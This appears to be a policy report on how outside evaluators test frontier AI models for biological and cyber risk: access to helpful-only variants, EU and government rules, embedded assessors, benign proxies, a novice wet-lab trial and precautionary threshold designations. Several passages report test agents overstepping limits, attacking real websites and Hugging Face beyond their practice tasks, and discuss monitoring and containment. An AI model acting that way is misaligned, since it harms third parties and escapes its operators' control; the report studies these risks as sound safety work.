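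| Work on the developer's premises | Whatever the developer allows, sometimes including checkpoints and past transcripts | Developer's servers | Visitors who learn sensitive details |
| Secure enclave | Whatever the approved test program computes | Protected hardware at either site | Flaws in the hardware or the program |
| Transfer of weights | Almost anything, including internal signals and the effect of any training | Evaluator's servers | A full copy that the developer can't recall |
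| Review of methods | Nothing directly, only whether the developer's tests were sound | Developer's servers | Any transcripts or data the reviewers receive |

Remote queries are enough for many tests of a closed-weight model, because most people who might misuse it would also have to use an interface. But these queries don't show what capabilities a thief could add by training stolen weights.

Outside access creates a conflict between detecting misuse and keeping tests private. A developer that logs every question can catch an evaluator's employee misusing the variant, but it also sees the evaluator's private test questions, which could end up in training data. OpenAI has offered some evaluators zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of their exchanges with the model. This protects the test but makes misuse harder for the developer to detect. The evaluator then needs to keep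 its own logs and have someone other than the testers check them.

Fine-tuning through an interface gets evaluators closer to measuring the most a model can do. The evaluator uploads examples, and the developer trains the model on its own servers. For dangerous subjects, the developer has to switch off the screening that normally rejects harmful examples, and it receives a copy of the evaluator's hazardous data. The evaluator is also limited to the training methods the interface offers.

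A secure enclave is hardware that keeps a program's memory encrypted while it runs and lets an outsider verify which program is running. In principle, the evaluator could load private questions, the developer could load the variant, and only scores would leave the enclave. The evaluator and developer would still have to agree on who may read the transcripts.

Transferring the weights gives an evaluator the most freedom, but the evaluator needs the hardware to run the model and security as good as the developer's. If the model is open-weight, the evaluator can download it and make its own variant, which it then has to guard.

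For gpt-oss, OpenAI chose to have METR and others review its methods because it thought few organisations outside the major AI companies could run malicious fine-tuning on that scale. The review couldn't provide an independent measurement of the result.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recommend shared names for levels of access, from black-box to white-box, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. These names usually describe how much of a model's inner workings an evaluator can see, so a request for access also needs to state which safeguards will be off. Black-box access to a strong helpful-only model could be more hazardous than white-box access to a weak one.

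### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals directly with access to helpful-only models. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, a group its drafters assumed would include 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign must use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The techniques listed include fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and extra computing time. If those people could remove the model's refusals, a test of the model with its refusals intact would not meet this standard.

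Evaluators must have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal signals, its written reasoning and the versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". The chapter gives a helpful-only model as an example, "if it exists", so it doesn't directly require a developer to make one. But a developer without one would still have to match what likely misusers could do, which would often mean removing refusals in some other way.

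The chapter treats 20 business days or more as enough time for most tests. It also requires enough computing and engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that might lower the scores.

Developers must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as another that already counts as safe. The second is for a developer that searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. It can go ahead without one but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could matter most in biology, where few organisations have both the subject knowledge and the security.

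An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The chapter does not specify how much payment would count as dependence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or by covering their computing costs, and says that payment never depends on the results.

Under the European Commission's text, a developer may not undermine an outside test by storing or analysing the questions and answers without the evaluator's express permission.

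The chapter's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so its security rules appear to cover elicited variants. A developer must keep a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, presumably including an evaluator's copy. It must also encrypt the weights, limit who can use them and review that access at least every six months. Background checks apply to employees and contractors who might get access to the weights, and the duty to give evaluators access does not override these checks.

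Evaluators need "appropriate" information security of their own, but the chapter doesn't define what that involves. Its security appendix also sets no deadline for deleting a variant.

### The British and American institutes

Government testers depend largely on developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. The American institute was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and reports that an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

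In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British institute AISI says it wants to help industry develop standards rather than mandate requirements. After its agents acted against outside targets in July, it paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October, it could resume most of its evaluations.

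On 16 October, CAISSI's parent agency and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices are aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Under the practices, operators should let an agent reach only an approved list of network addresses, and watch closely for any way of copying the weights or running the model unmonitored. A test should start or resume only if senior leaders find the risk acceptable.

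These practices focus on agents that break their operators' rules. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an incident counts under the new definition only if the agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. If an evaluator's employee asked a helpful-only model for weapons advice, the incident would not count, because the model would be following instructions. Some of the same controls, such as preventing unmonitored use, would still help.

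The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. SecureBio follows practices that expand on it. Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests for several developers, is writing a paper on containment. But there still appears to be no widely accepted standard for how an evaluator should store and delete a helpful-only variant.

### The industry's objection

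Developers worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. To prevent this, company employees might watch the evaluators work, and an evaluator embedded at one company might not be allowed to work at another at the same time, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

This is a reasonable concern about training code and data, since a visitor can remember a useful technique and repeat it elsewhere. It is a weaker reason to refuse remote queries to a helpful-only variant, which would reveal much less about how the company trained the model. The better reason to refuse them is that someone might misuse the answers.

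Protecting trade secrets can also keep the public from learning about risks. For example, an evaluator might need to describe the mix of biology data in a model's training set to explain why the model is dangerous, but the developer might treat that mix as a trade secret.

OpenAI's published contract excerpts classify the outputs of models it has not released to the general public as confidential and require written approval before publication. A company would not normally release a helpful-only variant, so the variant's outputs could remain confidential long after the ordinary version is released.

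Evaluators may also hold back to protect future access. METR and Redwood told readers of their Hugging Face report that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. According to Reuters, this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although they stood by its findings.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

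In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Both companies described the evaluators' access as comparable to an employee's.

Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will fund it directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would fail that test if the joint group counts as significant, and it might also struggle to meet the EU Code's definition of independence.

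In October, Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

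Transluce, a non-profit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the detailed terms give its staff narrower access than OpenAI employees have. The staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They will work on site, using devices that OpenAI provides. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It is taking no payment, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

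Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

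Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, a conclusion the published terms support.

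Employees may also be wary of talking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

These assessments mostly test whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its monitoring works. As described publicly, none of them would measure how much a helpful-only variant could help someone make a weapon. METR will run elicitation experiments, but their purpose is to find misaligned behaviour. Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI applied the same rule to capability tests, an evaluator could measure a helpful-only variant but not publish the result.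 The public would have to rely on the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's full findings.

### Custody from request to deletion

Suppose a biosecurity non-profit wants to know how much an unreleased closed model could help a novice. It asks for five named testers to have remote access to a helpful-only variant for 20 business days. The table shows one way to divide the responsibility.

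| Step | What each side does | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The evaluator states its question and the least access that would answer it | Evaluator |
| Approval | A named executive at the developer checks the testers and agrees when a test must stop | Developer, or the evaluator if it hid a conflict of interest |
| Creation | The developer makes the variant and registers every copy | Developer |
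| Access | The developer issues a separate login to each tester, with an expiry date | Developer for the settings, evaluator for a shared login |
| Testing | The evaluator confirms that its test environment is isolated, then runs and logs the tests | Evaluator, because it operates the environment |
| Incident | The evaluator stops the test and tells the developer the same day | Evaluator for late notice, developer for failing to cut off access |
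| Review | The evaluator keeps dangerous transcripts offline until a reviewer has checked them | Evaluator |
| Deletion | The developer cancels the logins and destroys the keys to every copy, and the evaluator deletes the transcripts | Each side for what it held |
| Confirmation | An outside auditor watches the deletion and compares it with the registry | Auditor for the check, developer for any unregistered copy |

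Responsibility for the testing step is the hardest to assign to either the developer or the evaluator. In August, OpenAI (2026) described a cyber test at Irregular in which the models were supposed to have no internet access. Irregular had misconfigured the environment, and the name of a fictional target matched a real domain, so a model broke into a real website. Irregular was responsible for the environment, but OpenAI could have asked for proof that it was isolated before supplying a model with reduced safeguards. OpenAI has since promised to review how it approves requests for lowered safeguards and internet access.

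One evaluator's mistake can also affect several developers. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario. Each developer might have assumed that another had already checked the environment.

When an evaluator reports a fault late, other tests can keep running with the same fault. AISI stopped its agents' unauthorised activity on 28 July, but OpenAI says it learned of it on 3 August. AISI may have needed that time to work out what had happened, but an early warning would have let OpenAI check other tests that used similar settings.

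An incident should also suspend the deletion date, because the American practices call for preserving weights and test environments as far as an investigation requires. The evaluator's duty to protect its transcripts needs to last just as long. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts ends confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret. A dangerous answer about biology might not count as a trade secret, though other clauses could cover it.

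Some faults are discovered only after a test is over. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing more than 141,000 past cyber test runs. SC Media's columnist asks whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty configuration months later could tell a customer which of the customer's tests used it. To do so, the evaluator would need a record of each run's model version, settings and date. That record needn't include the model's answers, so the evaluator could keep it for years after deleting the transcripts.

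## Harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones

Testers can sometimes avoid a hazardous test by giving the model a harmless task that needs the same skill. Researchers call such a task a benign proxy. For example, to estimate how well a model could help someone whose attempt to grow a dangerous virus had failed, testers might ask it to find the mistake in a routine laboratory procedure.

A harmless task works as a proxy for a dangerous one only if both include the step that limits an attacker. If novices usually fail because they can't keep cells alive, and both harmless and dangerous viruses need living cells to grow, then a model that helps with the harmless virus should also help with the dangerous one. But if novices usually fail because they can't get a restricted material, testers learn very little from the same proxy. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests of gpt-oss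 as benign proxies for "key bottleneck steps".

Proxies also reduce the need to remove a model's refusals, because an ordinary model usually answers harmless questions. In the four main biology tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, the model refused substantially only on the one with openly hazardous questions.

### Questions, laboratory work and simulated targets

Proxy questions are the easiest kind to use because testers can run them automatically on every new model, but the answers show only what the model can write. Proxy laboratory work, in which people handle harmless organisms with a model's help, also shows whether people can use the model's advice, but it takes months to organise and needs a real laboratory.

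In cyber tests, the model attacks practice software or an emulated network. The hacking is real and only the target is fake, so these proxies are usually closer to the dangerous task than those in biology. Wallace and colleagues say their cyber ranges were still simpler than a real company's systems. They treat a poor score as a strong sign that a model lacks key skills for attacking on its own, but don't treat a good score as proof that it has reached OpenAI's High threshold. Tests with fake targets can also cause real harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were supposed to be working on practice tasks.

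### Three sets of proxy questions

ProtocolQA has 82 multiple-choice questions, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model. ProtocolQA's makers changed or removed steps in published laboratory protocols. The model reads about the bad result of the altered protocol and has to choose the correction. OpenAI's version asks for a short written answer, which another model marks. An expert at the 80th percentile scores 54 per cent on that version.

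The form of the questions can greatly change the score. METR reports that an early version of ProtocolQA in OpenAI's gpt-oss study overestimated performance, and that OpenAI had to fix it and retest all the models. *LABBench2* (2026) is a harder successor to the set of tests that includes ProtocolQA, with open-ended answers and more realistic tasks, such as finding information in files. Models' accuracy was 26 to 46 per cent lower on it than on the original.

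ProtocolQA's protocols are public, so a model may have seen the correct versions in training. TroubleshootingBench avoids this by using unpublished procedures. The scientists who supplied them also described what would happen if someone got a particular step wrong. They submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52, with three questions on each. Many of the errors involve tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work, such as how to break up a tissue sample properly.

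OpenAI set the test's threshold at the 80th percentile of scores from only 12 other experts, who answered one question per protocol. In a group that small, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so choosing different experts could have moved the threshold noticeably. Each of the 52 questions is worth about two percentage points, so a model a few points below the threshold is only two or three answers away from it.

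*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a newer test of laboratory reasoning, points out that ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both measure whether a model can find a planted mistake. The prompt reveals that something is wrong and clearly describes the result. A novice may not notice a problem, or may describe it too badly for any model to diagnose it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) addresses part of this gap with 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because tests built around charts chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

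WMDP tests knowledge rather than troubleshooting. Li and colleagues wrote its questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. For example, a cyberweapon needs a way to spread and a trigger, and a question can cover one of these without explaining how to build the whole weapon. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

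A low WMDP score is less reassuring if the model can look things up, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models made good use of information they had never learned when a passage supplied it. Testers who rely on a low score therefore also need to test the model with a browser or a set of documents.

Newer tests require models to do more than answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents biology tasks that also need software skills, and reports that leading models match or exceed human experts. In one check, a laboratory robot successfully joined pieces of DNA by following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. If robots like this became easy to use, an attacker's lack of manual skill would matter less, and a proxy built around manual skill would no longer measure the limiting step.

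### The Active Site laboratory trial

The largest public test of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory ran from June to August 2025. As described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the non-profit Active Site randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

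Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that carries a gene for a glowing protein. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

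Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). That difference could easily be due to chance. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked.

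Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, which included a pipetting exercise and a measurement task. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from cutting success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that an enormous benefit from these models was unlikely.

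The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks. The actual rate was much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

#### What the trial says about question sets

The trial also tests proxy questions. A METR (2026) post by one of the trial's authors reports that by early 2025, o3 was beating 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The AI group could use o3 and other models that did well on biology tests, but it didn't complete the core tasks more often than the internet group.

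Specialists had expected a much bigger effect. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Hong and colleagues report average forecasts of 27 per cent for the AI group and 12 per cent for the internet group. After seeing the results, several people lowered their estimates of the risk.

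One explanation is that novices lack practical skills that text can't teach. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may also be poor at questioning a model and spotting its mistakes. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who uploaded more images or used the models more did no better at cell culture.

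*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives more weight to bad advice from the models. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces of DNA, but many of them requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on step could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent that the original count implies.

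Choosing the pieces needs no manual skill, so a better model could have prevented many of these failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers think a new trial might find a larger effect.

#### Evidence since the trial

No laboratory trial of this size with 2026 models appears to have been published. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the tasks were computer-based.

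Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer but much smaller trial. The company compared how well its Beam model and another model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Markers checked each plan for 14 elements it needed in order to work, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. One result was an outlier, and the findings were not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a trial this small can't establish that. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

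METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether question sets still predict anything useful. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million the post gives for the set of tests containing ProtocolQA. Time is a bigger problem than cost, because four new frontier models came out during the trial. A developer can strengthen a closed-weight model's safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem, but would need the trial's result before releasing an open-weight model.

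### What a proxy result implies

How much a proxy result should change a developer's mind depends on how good the proxy is and how common dangerous models are. In an invented example, 10 per cent of models are dangerous, and the proxy flags 90 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the proxy flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and misses 10. It also flags 180 of the 900 safe ones and clears 720.

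The proxy clears 730 models, of which 10 are dangerous, or 1.4 per cent. It flags 270, of which 90 are dangerous, or 33 per cent. A clear result is therefore quite reassuring, while a flagged model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous. In general, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is

*b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)],

where *b* is the share of models that are dangerous, *d* is the share of dangerous models that the proxy flags, and *f* is the share of safe models that it flags.

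As models improve, *b* will probably rise, and a model that the proxy clears will then be more likely to be dangerous. If half of all models were dangerous, 11 per cent of those that this proxy cleared would be too. A developer that relied on a proxy for its last model shouldn't assume that it gives the same assurance for the next one.

A second proxy can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, a model that both flagged would have a 69 per cent chance of being dangerous. But according to METR's post, scores on many benchmarks appear highly correlated, even across different subjects. Two sets of questions may therefore miss the same dangerous model, so a laboratory trial would probably add more information than a second set.

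### The circularity in checking a proxy

The 90 per cent in this example is the share of dangerous models that the proxy flags. To measure that share, testers need some models that they know are dangerous. They can know this only by measuring the dangerous capability, which is the test they were using the proxy to avoid.

They would also need quite a few such models. If they had ten and the proxy flagged nine, the estimated detection rate would be 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. At 55 per cent, about 6 per cent of cleared models would be dangerous, rather than 1.4 per cent.

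Testers can reduce the number of hazardous tests without eliminating them. A few well-guarded organisations could measure the dangerous capability directly in a small number of models, and everyone else could use the proxy that best predicted those results. The proxy might become less predictive for later models, however, because a model might have seen the proxy questions in training, or be good at written answers and bad at acting on them.

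Testers can also check parts of the chain safely. Li and colleagues showed that one set of questions could stand in for another by comparing their public questions with restricted ones. The Active Site trial let testers compare question scores with what people did in a laboratory. Neither study covers the last link, from work with a harmless virus to work with a dangerous one. For that, testers have to rely on experts who know both kinds of work to judge whether the difficult steps are the same.

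The harmless tasks in the Active Site trial left out some of the difficulty of a real attack. The trial provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and it split the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to set up the laboratory, get the materials and carry each product through to the next step, so a novice who passed all the tasks might still fail at the whole project.

### When harmless training creates a hazardous model

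When testers fine-tune a model to get its best score on a harmless proxy task, they may still give it a skill that is useful for harm. Wallace and colleagues note that training a model in ordinary science or cybersecurity could increase its dangerous capabilities as a by-product. Much of their biology training data appeared harmless.

A model trained on a good proxy may be hazardous even though no dangerous material went into it. A proxy is useful if the harmless and dangerous tasks share the limiting step, but then training that improves the model at that step on one task should also improve it on the other. If training raises the score without making the model any better at the dangerous task, perhaps because it has learned the style of the questions, the variant is safer but the new score is misleading.

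The risk is clearest in cyber tests, because the skills a model learns by breaking into practice software also apply to real software. In biology, the transfer is less certain. A model that gets better at diagnosing failed experiments might also help someone work with a dangerous virus, or it might lack specific knowledge that the harmless protocols never required.

Some proxy tests also need a model with reduced safeguards. The models in the Active Site trial ran without their safety classifiers, even though the participants worked with a harmless virus. Removing the classifiers did not alter the models' weights, but it gave 77 members of the public access to less restricted models for eight weeks.

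Testers can avoid creating a new variant by running the proxy task with only prompts, tools and extra computing time. The score will then be a weaker guide to what an attacker could achieve with further training. If testers train the model, they should guard the trained model according to what it can do, even if all the training data was harmless.

Outside safety tests, a company could also increase a model's dangerous capabilities without meaning to. METR's review of the gpt-oss study gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains an open-weight model for its own work and then publishes the weights. OpenAI had left this case out of the threats it asked METR to consider.

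## Treating a threshold as crossed without full elicitation

When a proxy test flags a model that may still be safe, the developer can build an elicited variant to find out. Alternatively, it can make a precautionary designation, applying the safeguards that a capability threshold calls for because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. In principle, this removes the need to build the variant, but developers have usually made such designations while testing continued.

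### The record since May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the stronger ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that it had not shown to be far enough below a capability threshold. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction.

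According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it would apply these protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and expected to need practice with the safeguards. It also noted that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold.

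Anthropic still tested Opus 4. According to its system card, it ran tests on several helpful-only snapshots from different points in training and on versions with safety training. It also ran trials to measure how much the model helped people, and brought in outside experts to try to draw out dangerous behaviour. It concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, but it ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up, as its policy required. It kept the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the extra protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

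In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised this decision and the extensive outside red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) that accompanied it. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating, in almost the same words, when it released the model the next month.

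OpenAI took longer to treat a threshold as crossed without full elicitation in cybersecurity. It judged its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High, while predicting that models would cross the threshold soon. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* also places the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to reach that level. Its tests for this level were hacking challenges and CVE-Bench, a set of tasks based on known software flaws. By September it had retired both because newer models scored too well on them to be told apart.

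#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first made a precautionary decision about GPT-6 Astra and later replaced it with a finding. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without a person guiding it, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company had run internal tests for a few days and heard from experts, and could not rule out that the model met this definition.

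OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and said it would bring in government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many tasks were still on hold 11 days later, along with the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. The reasons for the slowdown were the concern about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face.

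On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the further testing had found that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account in less than 12 hours.

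The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts had shown success against one browser and one operating system, but the definition refers to "many" systems, so the September designation still involved some judgement.

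### Whether developers did less elicitation

No developer appears to have cited a precautionary designation as a reason to test less. Anthropic used one to act before finishing its tests, as did OpenAI with Astra. The further tests on Astra produced hazardous material that a developer could avoid by stopping at "cannot rule out", including working attacks on software that people use. OpenAI reported the flaws these attacks exploited to the software's makers, who might otherwise not have known about them.

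OpenAI comes closest to avoiding the need for a helpful-only version in how it handles refusals in its biology tests. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent, well below the experts' 80 per cent, but it refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. Whether Astra scored above or below the experts therefore depended on about 16 questions, which a helpful-only version could have answered. OpenAI was going to treat the model as High anyway, so the cautious upper estimate was enough.

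But OpenAI had made a helpful-only version of Astra to check it against the Critical level in biology. On a test of predicting which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter, the ordinary model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45, against a provisional threshold of 0.75. Neither version reached the threshold on any of the four current tests. SecureBio also received a helpful-only checkpoint for its own tests. Treating Astra as High saved some work, but a hazardous variant was still made and given to an outside evaluator.

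Treating a threshold as crossed can make a variant unnecessary only if the next threshold is well above the model's score. Suppose a model scores 40 on a scale where the first threshold is 50 and the second is 80. Testers who have only prompted the model allow a margin of 25 for what more effort might achieve, so it could reach 65. Without modifying the model, they can show that it is below the second threshold but not that it is below the first. If the next model scores 60, the same margin means it could reach 85. The testers then have to make a variant to justify a narrower margin, or treat the model as past the second threshold too.

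Anthropic's testing shifted towards a higher threshold within one release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.1 lists tests to rule out ASL-4 first, followed by "additional" tests for ASL-3.

### Where the approach works

Precautionary designation suits a closed-weight model when the developer already has good safeguards and can tolerate a false alarm. Claude Opus 4 met these conditions fairly well. Anthropic did not release the weights, so it could tighten or remove the protections later. Its new classifiers blocked a narrow range of content about biological weapons, and it expected them to raise the cost of running the model only moderately. When Anthropic repeated the biology prompts from one of its refusal tests with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response.

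If Opus 4 had turned out to be below the threshold, Anthropic would have used some extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions. It would also have gained experience with safeguards that it expected later models to need.

A false alarm does more harm in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers do much of the same work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones with no obvious connection to security. It estimated that its internal monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Developers can reduce the harm to defenders by giving vetted users fuller access, as OpenAI planned to do.

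### Where it fails

#### Open-weight release

A precautionary designation is of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, because most of the safeguards it calls for no longer work. A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability would have to keep the weights private, so a false alarm could block the open-weight release. This makes full elicitation before release, as with gpt-oss, more valuable for open-weight models. The developer can still use a precautionary designation while the weights are private, or offer the model only through an API.

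#### The highest threshold

A developer may have to stop when a model reaches the highest threshold, as under OpenAI's rule for Critical models. With Astra, OpenAI paused some work and moved the rest into more secure systems. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical, and began releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI could proceed because it judged its new safeguards sufficient. Even so, it described the cost and delay to its research as great, which gives developers a reason to demand stronger evidence before declaring a model Critical.

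The same decision would be harder in biology. OpenAI is still preparing for a Critical biology model and working out which safeguards to use, so if it could not rule that level out, its only good option might be to stop. It therefore relies on tests to show that a model is below Critical, but says that thresholds for several of them are difficult to set. It based its provisional thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

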